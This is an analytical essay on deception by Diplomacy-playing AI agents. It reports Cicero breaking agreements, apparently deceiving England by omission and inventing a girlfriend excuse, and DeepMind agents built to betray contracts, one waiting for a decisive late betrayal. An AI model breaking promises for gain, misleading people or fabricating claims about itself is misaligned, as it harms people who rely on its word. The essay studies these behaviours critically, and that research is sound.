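In one version, called Mutual Proposal, the only available contract is a peace agreement. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help another unit do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without peace and proposes the contract if peace gives it a better chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.

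In the other version, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order the two players will give. Each agent can propose one contract to each other player. It then chooses one from those it has proposed or received, and that contract takes effect if the other player in it chooses it too.

An agent therefore has to find contracts that its partner will also want. The Propose-Choose agents rank contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two players' gains over what each could expect without the contract. For example, a contract that raises each player's chance of winning by 4 percentage points scores 4 × 4 = 16. A contract that raises one player's chance by 9 points and the other's by 1 scores only 9, even though the total gain is larger.

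When agents had to keep their contracts, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as non-negotiators under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" agrees to contracts but chooses its moves as if it had not. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever it estimates that its best move that violates the contract is better than its best move that keeps it. Both types did better than agents that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

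The Conditional Deviator chooses its moves much as Cicero does, but with a threshold of zero instead of 0.0066. It also relies more on the partner keeping the deal than Cicero does, since Cicero's planner allows for the partner breaking it.

### How punishment changes the result

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. A "Binary Negotiator" makes no more contracts with a player who has broken one with it. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. A "Sanctioning Agent" goes further and tries to make the offender lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses the action that maximises

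V(own) − α · V(offender)

Here V is a player's estimated chance of winning, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to punishment. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one action would give the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 15%, while another would give them 18% and 8%. The differences are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the agent chooses the second action, which lowers its own chance by 2 points and the offender's by 7.

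When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. The deviators broke contracts even for slight gains, so they usually provoked punishment early in the game.

A more patient agent might avoid this, so the researchers built a "Learned Deviator". It keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested combinations of thresholds for these two conditions against six Sanctioning Agents, running more than 40,000 games for each combination. The table shows the results for the best thresholds.

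| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did so | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), DeepMind's summary of the study, attributes the high share of kept contracts to the sanctions. The comparison with the other deviators supports this, but the share overstates how far a partner could rely on the agent, because the few contracts it breaks are those where it has a lot to gain and its partners can do little in response. A partner who trusted the agent because of its record would be most likely to suffer when the stakes were high.

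The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with an even share of 14%. It waited for a favourable position before breaking a contract and might have won many of those games anyway, so breaking the contract may have raised its chances by less than the difference suggests. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy this way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

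Punishment also harms the agents that carry it out. The Sanctioning Agents punish because the researchers programmed them to. If these agents could keep learning, they might find that they did better by ignoring broken contracts, or by breaking some themselves. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that cooperation may also require repeated games with the same opponents or a system for tracking reputations.

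### Remedies for an agent that uses language

It is harder to tell whether an agent has broken a promise made in English than one made in a formal contract. If Austria writes "I'll probably support you", it is unclear whether it has committed itself to anything. Players also tend to leave out details of the moves they discuss. Cicero's intent model can predict the orders that go with a message, but it predicts orders for every unit without marking which ones the speaker has promised. Most remedies for broken promises would first need a way to identify what was promised.

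One remedy is to make promises binding. After Austria promised the support from Serbia, the planner would consider only actions that included it. If the other players behaved as before, this could lower Austria's expected score but not raise it, because the planner would have fewer actions to choose from. Austria could benefit only if the others became more willing to cooperate, and they would have little reason to unless they knew that Austria could not break its word.

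In the DeepMind experiments, agents with binding contracts did better than agents that could not negotiate, but they did much worse against opponents who could break contracts. Those experiments did not use a language model, which would add another danger. Cicero's dialogue model sometimes contradicts the plan, so if Cicero had to keep every promise, a mistaken promise could force it to make a bad move.

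Punishment by other players deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Conditional Deviators kept breaking contracts even when this made them lose, because they considered only the immediate gain. The Learned Deviator kept most of its contracts because the researchers had tuned it in games against agents that punished it. Cicero's value function was trained on games without messages, so it could not learn that players punish broken promises. Punishment would therefore lower Cicero's score without making it much more reliable. The evidence for this remedy, too, comes from the DeepMind agents and not from agents with a language model.

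A third possibility is to store a list of promises, each with its recipient and turn. Whenever the plan changed, the program would check the new plan against the list and could tell Italy that the support was no longer coming. The list would also preserve promises that no longer fit into the imitation model's input.

Keeping the list would not affect Cicero's playing strength unless the extra computation slowed its replies, but sending corrections could either help or hurt its play. If Austria needed its Serbian unit elsewhere for defence, a correction would let Italy call off the attack on Bulgaria and might preserve the alliance. If Austria had decided to attack Italy, a correction could warn Italy and reduce Austria's gain. Some changes would come too late in the turn to announce.

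The planner could also use such a list to charge Cicero for breaking its word. It would then choose the action a that maximises

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a) − c · n(a)

Here n(a) is the number of promises that action a would break, and c is the penalty for breaking one. At odds of 9 to 1, the gain needed to break a single promise would rise from 0.0066 to 0.0066 + c. Cicero's present rule is the case where c is zero, while a very large c would make promises practically binding. In the last-turn example, a penalty of 0.05 would be enough to stop Cicero from taking the extra centre.

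This penalty, c, would lower Cicero's expected score according to its own value function, but it might improve its actual results. If players who break promises lose future support, the present estimates overstate the benefit of breaking a promise, and a suitable c would correct them. Researchers could look for that value in records of human games by measuring how much support players lose after breaking a promise. Raising the weight of 0.003 would be a cruder solution because it would also make Cicero more likely to copy ordinary human mistakes.

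Bakhtin and colleagues compared versions of Cicero without intents, without nonsense filters and without dialogue, but they did not test a version with a list of promises or a penalty for breaking them. The effects described here are therefore predictions from the design. Even if the penalty worked as intended, Cicero would still break a promise when the gain was large enough, so its partners would have to consider both the promise and what Cicero could gain by breaking it.

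## Lying and deception: the dispute over Cicero

Cicero can promise something it plans to do and later change its plan, and nothing in the program requires it to warn the other player. Its developers still called it honest, while critics who read its game transcripts called it a liar. They disagree partly about what happened in a few games and partly about what counts as lying.

### What each side claimed

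Near the end of the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they achieved human-level performance by using the planner to control Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They concede in the next paragraph that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

In a 2022 tweet, Mike Lewis, one of the Cicero paper's authors, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", though he added that it sometimes changes its mind. Critics often quote a stronger claim, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues trace these words to Lewis's tweet and take them to mean that Cicero would never attack its allies. But Lewis's claim covers only what Cicero plans when it sends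 each message, so it leaves Cicero free to attack an ally later.

Meta also promoted Cicero as honest on its project page, where it captioned one video as a discussion of the program's "strength as a Diplomacy player through its use of honesty".

Park and colleagues published their survey as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They accuse Cicero of planning deceptions in advance, breaking deals and telling "bald-faced lies", and say they found many examples in the game transcripts that the Cicero paper had not reported. In a shorter summary of the survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues write that Meta's claims of honesty "are false". The Cicero paper and the tweet came out before the survey, so neither addresses its examples.

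The two sides also use different standards. For Park and colleagues, a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. Lewis's tweet covers only the first condition. A sincere promise that Cicero later broke would therefore be dishonest by Park and colleagues' standard but not by Lewis's.

### The promise to England

The survey's main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that France and Germany were ready to attack, and mentioned that England thought it had French support.

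Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany.

The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero sincerely befriended England and later turned against it. But Cicero computes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it could have planned the attack with Germany, switched to supporting England while talking with England, and then switched back to the attack.

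The promise itself could have caused the second switch by making England less wary, which would have made an attack more advantageous. Cicero's design allows for this kind of betrayal, and game 438141 may be a real case of it.

Alternatively, the plan may never have changed, and the dialogue model may have written a promise that contradicted it. The promise would then have been insincere when Cicero sent it, but because of an error in generating the message. The planner chooses orders and cannot direct the dialogue model to write a false promise. In development tests, about 0.9% of the messages that passed the intent-correspondence filter still contradicted their intents. At that rate, about 47 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league would have done so.

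The promise may also have been about a later turn. Because orders are simultaneous, France could protect the North Sea on the current turn only by ordering a unit to support England's fleet in advance. If the promise was about later turns, it contradicted no plan, because the planner had not yet chosen orders for them.

| Explanation | France's planned orders when it wrote to England | France's planned orders when it wrote to Germany again |
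|---|---|---|
| The plan changed twice | Support for England in the North Sea | No support for England |
| The dialogue model contradicted the plan | No support for England | No support for England |
| The promise was about a later turn | None yet for that turn | None yet for that turn |

A record of Cicero's planned orders at each message would show which explanation is right. Meta released the league games as data files. The README for its code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes them as game data and visualizations that include only conversations with players who agreed to publication. It does not mention intents. For game 438141, the release covers France's conversations with England, Germany and Russia. Anyone can therefore check the order of the messages, including those the survey omits, but the messages alone cannot show what Cicero planned when it sent them.

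Researchers could estimate the missing plans by rerunning Cicero's planner on the board and conversations as they stood just before the promise. Meta released the code and offers the models on request. The planner makes many random draws, so a single run might not reproduce the original plan. But if France's orders included support for England in 95 of 100 runs, the promise was probably sincere, and if in only two, it probably was not. The estimate would be less precise because France's conversations with the other three players are missing.

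Even if the promise was sincere, Cicero's final message to Germany is hard to defend. By then Cicero was encouraging the attack, and it told Germany about England's mistaken belief without correcting England. Chisholm and Feehan would count letting such a belief persist as deception by omission. Park and colleagues may therefore be right that Cicero deceived England in this game, even if they are wrong that it planned to do so from the start.

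### Broken agreements with England and Russia

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. The agreement was sincere if the orders Cicero had planned for France kept French units out of the zone. A single change of plan could explain the proposal to Germany, so this is weaker evidence of lying than the promise about the North Sea. Park and colleagues classify it as betrayal and allege premeditation only in the other example.

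In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues take this example from a 2022 tweet by Haydn Belfield, who thought Cicero seemed to have deceived Russia and was now justifying the deception.

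The agreement and the explanation need to be judged separately. If Cicero made the agreement on an earlier turn, the planner had not yet chosen the orders for the attack, so Cicero may have broken its promise without lying. If it made the agreement on the turn of the attack, whether it lied depends on the orders it was planning when it agreed.

The explanation was not based on planned orders. The planner may well have predicted a Russian attack, but it does not give the dialogue model its predictions about Russia's next move or its reasons for choosing an action. The dialogue model had learned from people what players say after attacking a neighbour, and it wrote something similar. Its explanation may have been correct, but only by chance. The phrase "to be honest" makes the explanation more misleading, because it suggests that Cicero was reporting how it had made the decision.

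### The invented girlfriend

During one game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When Cicero, playing France, returned, another player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, another of the paper's authors, posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke.

A change of plan can't explain this message, and its truth doesn't depend on any list of orders. The dialogue model's input includes the time since the last message but nothing about the servers. The model had learned from human players, who sometimes leave a game to take a call. The researchers tried to stop inventions of this kind with a list of blocked words.

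Park and colleagues call the excuse a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it more as a person. In an appendix, they say that Cicero made the excuse to win the game by building trust. Cicero's design gives little support for this claim, because neither the planner nor the value-based filter estimates how trust gained on one turn will affect later turns. The excuse may have increased trust, but Cicero probably did not select it for that reason.

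### How the verdict depends on the definition

A lie, as traditionally defined, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the hearer to believe. For promises about the current turn, Cicero's planned orders can stand in for its beliefs, so a promise that contradicts them meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because no part of Cicero, including the value-based filter, aims to create a false belief.

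Some philosophers define lying without requiring an intention to deceive. Park and colleagues quote Roy Sorensen's view that "lying is just asserting what one does not believe". This definition works well for Cicero's promises but gives an odd result for the girlfriend excuse. If Cicero has no beliefs about why it was away, it does not believe any explanation it gives, so it would have been lying even if it had correctly blamed the servers.

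Under the survey's own definition, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. It need not have beliefs or intend to deceive. Cicero could meet this definition even if every promise matched its plan at the time, if it regularly won other players' trust with promises and then profited by dropping them. A few examples cannot establish such a pattern. The girlfriend excuse is also hard to call systematic, since it was a single improvised remark.

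Players' broader belief that Cicero was a person was systematic, but the researchers were partly responsible for it because they kept Cicero's participation secret, in part to test whether it could pass as human.

Elsewhere in the survey, Park and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means making true statements, from honesty, which means making statements that match the system's internal representation of the world. Lewis's claim that Cicero's messages match its current plans is close to a claim that Cicero is honest in this sense, which does not require a system to keep its promises. The broken agreements would therefore show that Cicero was dishonest only if its plans contradicted the agreements when it made them.

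| Example | Statement the speaker takes to be false | Systematic cause of false beliefs | Broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend England | Only if the planned orders included no support | Only as part of a wider pattern | Yes, if France gave no support |
| Demilitarized zone | Only if the planned orders entered the zone | Only as part of a wider pattern | Yes, if France entered the zone |
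| Agreement with Russia | Only if Cicero already planned the attack | Only as part of a wider pattern | Yes |
| Girlfriend excuse | No, because Cicero had no information about its absence | Doubtful for one remark | No, because it promised nothing |

These verdicts assume that a program can have beliefs. Park and colleagues defend this assumption with functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on its role in a system and not on what the system is made of. They also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's stricter view that beliefs must be internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Cicero's planned orders come close to meeting this test, because each order has a definite meaning and influences both what Cicero writes and how it moves. Cicero has no comparable internal state about a girlfriend, so one can consistently hold that it could lie about its moves but not about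 its private life.

Park and colleagues also consider the view that language models play roles and do not believe what they say. Cicero's girlfriend excuse fits this description well, since the dialogue model was writing as a human player would. Park and colleagues reply that a system playing a deceptive role can still do harm. This is a fair point about consequences, but it does not help decide whether Cicero planned its deceptions.

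### Measuring Cicero's messages

Examples show that Cicero sometimes misled people, but they don't show how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the rate, using games among copies of Cicero and games with people.

The researchers first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. They ran 60 games at each of three levels of communication. At the first level, the three copies used ordinary English. At the second, only messages about game actions got through. At the third, the program replaced each message with a random one that a person playing the same country had sent in the same year of an earlier game.

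The level of communication made little difference. Messages about game actions did best, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), but this could easily be chance. By contrast, playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

In these games, meaningful messages were hardly more useful to Cicero than random ones, which suggests that it did not need skilful lies to do well. But the messages went only to copies of Cicero. People may respond differently to a promise, so the result does not rule out that Cicero's messages sometimes gave it an advantage over people.

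The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Unlike the league players, these people knew they would face an AI. The games usually lasted 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. Cicero won 20 of the 24. It finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria.

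Wongkamjan and colleagues used three measures:

- A broken commitment is a move that a player promises or agrees to make but leaves out of the final orders.
- A lie is a message that its human sender labels as one. This method follows Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who in *It Takes Two to Lie* had Diplomacy players label the messages they sent and received.
- Persuasion occurs when one player suggests a move that was not in another player's initial plan, and the other player then makes it.

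Cicero could not label its own messages as lies, so it can be compared directly with people only on broken commitments and persuasion. The researchers count a broken commitment as deception even if the speaker did not intend to deceive, because it can leave the listener with a false belief. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but then has to defend Denmark and doesn't tell England, it has deceived England by this standard.

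To find commitments, a program translated each message into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who is doing what. The program then compared the moves it found with the final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
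| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke commitments less often per message than people did, but it sent about twice as many messages, an average of 205 per game compared with 107 for each person. The number of detected broken commitments per game was therefore nearly the same, about 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person. These figures don't show what share of their commitments Cicero or people broke, because the study divides by all messages, not by the number of commitments.

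The gap between people and Cicero is clearer in persuasion. Both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. This may be partly because players knew Cicero was a machine and distrusted it, so its promises may have been more persuasive in the anonymous league.

### How reliable the rates are

The program that detected broken commitments made many mistakes. It flagged 39 of 4,792 sampled messages, but experts agreed with only 20 of those flags, so about half were wrong. It also missed eight broken commitments that the experts had found, more than a quarter of the real cases.

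Many of the errors came from the translation step. The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched translations made by hand. Training on Diplomacy messages and other improvements raised the score from 22.8 to 66.6, but many errors remained. In one case, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced it out. The program treated this as a promise to move to Serbia and reported a broken commitment when Italy did not move there. It could also invent a move when a player replied with just "Sure".

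The program also missed deception that did not involve a specific move. In one game, a person playing Italy falsely told Turkey, played by Cicero, that Italy was open to an alliance, but promised no particular order. The program looked back only one message when matching replies to proposals, so it missed agreements that took shape over a longer conversation.

These errors may not affect people and Cicero equally. For example, if people lied mostly about alliances while Cicero mostly dropped promised moves, the program would miss more of the people's deception and make Cicero look worse by comparison. If people gave more short replies that the program misread than Cicero did, Cicero would look better by comparison. The difference per message is therefore less certain than it appears from the counts.

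The players' own labels have different problems. People labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% and 2.0%. People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as they lied to other people, rather than the six times suggested by the reported percentages.

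People also suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected one another. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey after the games, people agreed in about 17% of responses that the AI players had communicated transparently, and in about 45% that the human players had.

Suspicion was a poor guide to lying, however. Players marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders said only five of them were. In a sample of 1,868 messages that people received, the recipients suspected 289, while experts considered 12 to be lies. The higher suspicion of Cicero is therefore better evidence of how its messages sounded than of how often it lied.

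Experts also had trouble identifying lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, experts judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had labelled only three of these as lies. The senders had also labelled as lies 72 messages that the experts missed. In one case, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and labelled the message truthful, then moved there. In another, a person playing England said they were holding London, also in a message labelled truthful, but moved the army to Edinburgh. The players had apparently changed their plans, as Cicero may have done in game 438141.

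This is a serious problem for any attempt to identify lies from transcripts, including the one by Park and colleagues. Transcripts can show that a player broke a promise, but usually not what the player intended when making it. The labels may contain mistakes, and 16 messages are a small sample, but the results give no reason to think readers can reliably tell a lie from a change of plan.

Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded some of Cicero's intents, which could have helped show whether its messages were sincere when it sent them. They used the initial intents to measure persuasion but compared promises only with final orders. They recorded 2,632 intents for more than 20,000 messages, so most messages probably had no recorded intent of their own. The study therefore measures how often Cicero broke its promises but does not establish how often its messages were insincere when sent.

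### Selected examples and overall rates

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If Cicero broke commitments to people in the league as often as it did in the later games, the detection program would have flagged about 40 of its 5,277 messages, or one per game. That is enough for a critic to find many examples, even though the program would have left more than 99% of the messages unflagged. This is a rough estimate, because the league's shorter turns and unsuspecting players could have changed the rate.

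A low rate per message can also hide serious harm. Most messages are greetings, questions or suggestions, and a player may need to break only one important promise to win a game. Game 438141 could be an example. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win it with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But Cicero also won most of the later games, against people who knew they were playing an AI, so it might have won this one without the deception.

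The examples show that Cicero's agreements were unreliable and that it could invent facts about itself, but not that it planned deceptions in advance or systematically betrayed its allies. The rates suggest that it broke its word about as often per game as people did, a modest result for a program its developers called largely honest.

### Whether the rules of Diplomacy are a defence

Meta's researchers can point out that the game permits lying. Bakhtin and colleagues note that players must allow for others being dishonest or changing their plans. People who join a Diplomacy league accept this risk, so a broken promise about a fleet does them little wrong. The honesty of other players is also a natural standard for judging the word "largely", and by this standard the later games give Meta some support.

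But Meta's researchers claimed that Cicero was honest, not just that it followed the rules, and they presented this as an achievement in a game where dishonesty is common. Critics are entitled to test that claim, and a lie counts against it even if the rules make lying acceptable.

The rules of Diplomacy also do not justify everything Cicero said. League players had agreed to a game in which opponents might lie about alliances and attacks, but they had not knowingly agreed to play against a machine that would claim to have a girlfriend. That excuse did little harm, but it is not the kind of lie Diplomacy players expect.

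Park and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest. Cicero is a weak example of this kind of learning. Its self-play contained no messages, so reinforcement learning could not reward it for a successful lie, and its dialogue model learned by imitating people. Its broken promises are better explained by its planner, which gives promises little weight and is not required to announce a change of plan. Its false excuse is better explained by the dialogue model writing about matters that the plan does not cover.

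Park and colleagues also argue that Meta could have studied cooperation in a collaborative game, where a program would have less to gain from deception. This might have produced a more honest program, but it would have been a much easier test, giving little evidence of how the program would behave when lying would help it win. Meta AI defends Diplomacy as a "safe sandbox" for studying such conflicts between objectives. That is a good reason to use it, but it also makes it more important to record the program's plans alongside its messages, so that others can check the claim of honesty.

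## Credibility: when a planning agent's words are worth believing

Italy must decide whether to rely on Austria's promise of support from Serbia before it submits its orders. It cannot see Austria's plan, and people are poor at spotting lies in Diplomacy messages. But it can work out what Austria would gain by keeping the promise or breaking it. Economists have a theory of when such reasoning justifies belief, and Cicero's planner treats incoming messages in a similar way.

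### How much a free message can convey

Economists call messages like those in Diplomacy "cheap talk". *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) defines these as messages with "no direct payoff implications". Such a message affects the outcome only if it changes what somebody does.

How much a message can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the hearer's. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two common views, that cheap talk generally leads people to an efficient result and that nobody should believe it.

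*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose Germany knows how serious a Russian threat is on a scale from 0 to 1, and England considers every level equally likely. England wants to send exactly as much help as the threat requires, while Germany always wants 0.1 more. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the help sent and the amount it wants. If England believed exact figures, Germany would overstate the threat by 0.1, so England has no reason to believe them.

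A vaguer report can still be credible. Germany calls the threat "minor" if it is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. England responds with the average need in each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the threat is exactly 0.3, Germany wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers the smaller response when the threat is lower and the larger one when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

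As the two players' interests move apart, Germany can credibly distinguish fewer levels of threat.

| Extra help Germany wants | Largest number of ranges it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so its messages convey nothing |

Shared interests make informative talk possible but do not guarantee it. If England ignores everything Germany writes, Germany has no reason to write anything meaningful, and England then loses nothing by ignoring it. Economists call this a "babbling" equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that if the players settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

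### When a promise is credible

A promise describes the speaker's own next move, which the speaker can still change. Game theorists apply two tests to promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the hearer believed it and acted on it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose Austria and Italy can each attack Turkey or keep their units on their shared border. Austria promises to attack. The table gives Austria's payoffs in two versions of the game, and Italy's mirror them.

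| What the players do | Austria's payoff in the first game | Austria's payoff in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack Turkey | 5 | 3 |
| Austria stays and Italy attacks | 3 | 5 |
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |
| Austria attacks and Italy stays | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, a Stag Hunt, the promise is self-committing. If Italy believes it and attacks, Austria gets 5 by attacking too and only 3 by staying. In the second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, Austria gets 5 by staying and 3 by attacking. Austria would break the promise as soon as Italy relied on it, so Italy should not believe it. The promise would become self-committing if Austria stood to lose more than 2 points later in the game as punishment for breaking it.

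Even in the Stag Hunt, the promise is not self-signalling. If Austria is too cautious to attack, it still wants Italy to attack, because Austria then gets 3 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as a willing Austria. If staying while Italy attacked gave Austria 0 instead of 3, a cautious Austria would prefer Italy to stay too, and the promise would pass both tests.

Many Diplomacy negotiations fall between these cases. England and France may both want Belgium, but each would rather let the other take it than have their units block each other. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies a similar conflict between firms deciding whether to enter the same market, and finds that cheap talk helps them coordinate but cannot ensure that they always succeed.

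Suppose two players can each move into Belgium. Taking it is worth 3, letting the other player take it is worth 1, and both get 0 if both move or neither does. With no talk and no way to tell the players apart, each moves with probability 3/4 in equilibrium, and exactly one moves 37.5% of the time. Now suppose they first announce simultaneously whether they want Belgium. If only one claims it, they follow the announcements; otherwise they play as before. In equilibrium, each claims Belgium 90% of the time, and the chance that exactly one moves rises to about 49%. Talk helps only a little because each player has a strong reason to claim Belgium.

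### How Cicero's planner uses incoming messages

Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, estimates whether the speaker would do better by acting differently than the message indicates, which is similar to the test for a self-committing promise. Cicero does not separately judge whether an incoming message is a lie.

Suppose Cicero plays Italy in the two games above and is going to attack Turkey. Austria makes the same promise in both games, and the imitation model predicts a 90% chance that Austria will keep it. If each point in the table is worth 0.02 of the final score and λ is 0.03, piKL raises that chance to 97% in the Stag Hunt and lowers it to 70% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

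The planner does not apply the second test, since it does not calculate whether a player who meant to break the promise would have sent the same message. It can get this information only from the imitation model, which learned how often people who wrote similar messages acted on them.

Russia's false thanks to England moved the imitation model from 94% on Norway to 85% on Belgium. Russia wanted the army in Belgium whatever England was planning, so it had a reason to send the thanks either way. England knew it had not agreed to anything, so it should have learned nothing from the message about its own best move.

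If Cicero plays England, its planner compares the expected scores of the two moves. The value function does not receive messages, so the thanks cannot directly raise Belgium's estimated value. The thanks can still affect Cicero's choice through the small bonus for moves that people would usually make. If the imitation model gives Belgium 85% and Norway 10% after the thanks, the bonus favours Belgium by 0.003 · ln(0.85/0.10), or about 0.0064. Cicero still goes to Norway if it expects that move to increase its final score by more than this relative to Belgium.

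Planning protects Cicero when a false message recommends a clearly worse move. If two moves are almost equally good, the message can still affect which one Cicero chooses. A false message can also distort Cicero's predictions of other players' moves, since those start from the same imitation model. Bakhtin and colleagues' claim that planning "eliminates this weakness" is therefore too strong.

### How far other players should believe Cicero

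In cheap-talk theory, the speaker chooses whatever message serves it best. Cicero's planner has less freedom, because the dialogue model writes from the orders Cicero plans to give. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. When Cicero discusses its own orders for the current turn, it is closer to such a speaker than most people are.

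A player who knew this could take advantage of it. Suppose Italy asks Austria, played by Cicero, whether it plans to move to Venice. A "no" would be good evidence that Cicero has no such plan at that moment. If Cicero changed the subject, Italy should be suspicious, because a peaceful Austria could say no. In disclosure models, hearers likewise assume the worst about what a speaker leaves out.

Cicero's "no" would still be weak evidence of what it will do when the turn ends, because it could calculate a new plan after answering and break its word for a small gain. Italy would need to judge whether Cicero's planner would still choose to stay out of Venice once Italy stopped defending it. The design makes Cicero's statements about its present plan more credible than cheap talk, but its promises are credible mainly when keeping them is its best move or close to it.

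The league players could not reason this way, because they did not know that they were facing Cicero.

### Why simulated games cannot measure honesty

One way to try to measure the value of honest or sensible messages is to remove parts of Cicero and check how much its score falls. Bakhtin and colleagues ran such tests by playing one agent of one type against six copies of another. Each pairing played 280 games, 40 with the single agent playing each of the seven countries.

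| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Cicero without outgoing messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| More talkative Cicero | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| More talkative Cicero without intents or any filters | 52.0% | not tested |
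| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| More talkative imitation agent | 23.6% | 4.8% |

The talkative versions sent about four times as many messages. They used the league's setting, in which Cicero sends each scheduled message after about 15 seconds instead of waiting as long as a person would.

Removing the intents and filters slightly raised Cicero's score against imitation agents, but the increase could be due to chance. Removing the filters may have helped by letting Cicero send more messages, while hurting in other ways. The talkative setting, by contrast, added 18 percentage points.

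Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the human games. Players who send someone many friendly messages tend to be on friendly terms with that person, so the imitation agents learned to respond to many friendly messages with friendly moves. The correlation makes sense among people, who have limited time and probably spend more of it on their allies. A program can send extra messages with almost no effort, so the number it sends is much weaker evidence of its intentions.

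Games against these agents are therefore a poor test of honesty. A version of Cicero that constantly made friendly false promises might beat them as easily as a truthful one. Nobody tested such a version, but Cicero did just as well against them when its messages were not based on planned orders and not filtered for nonsense.

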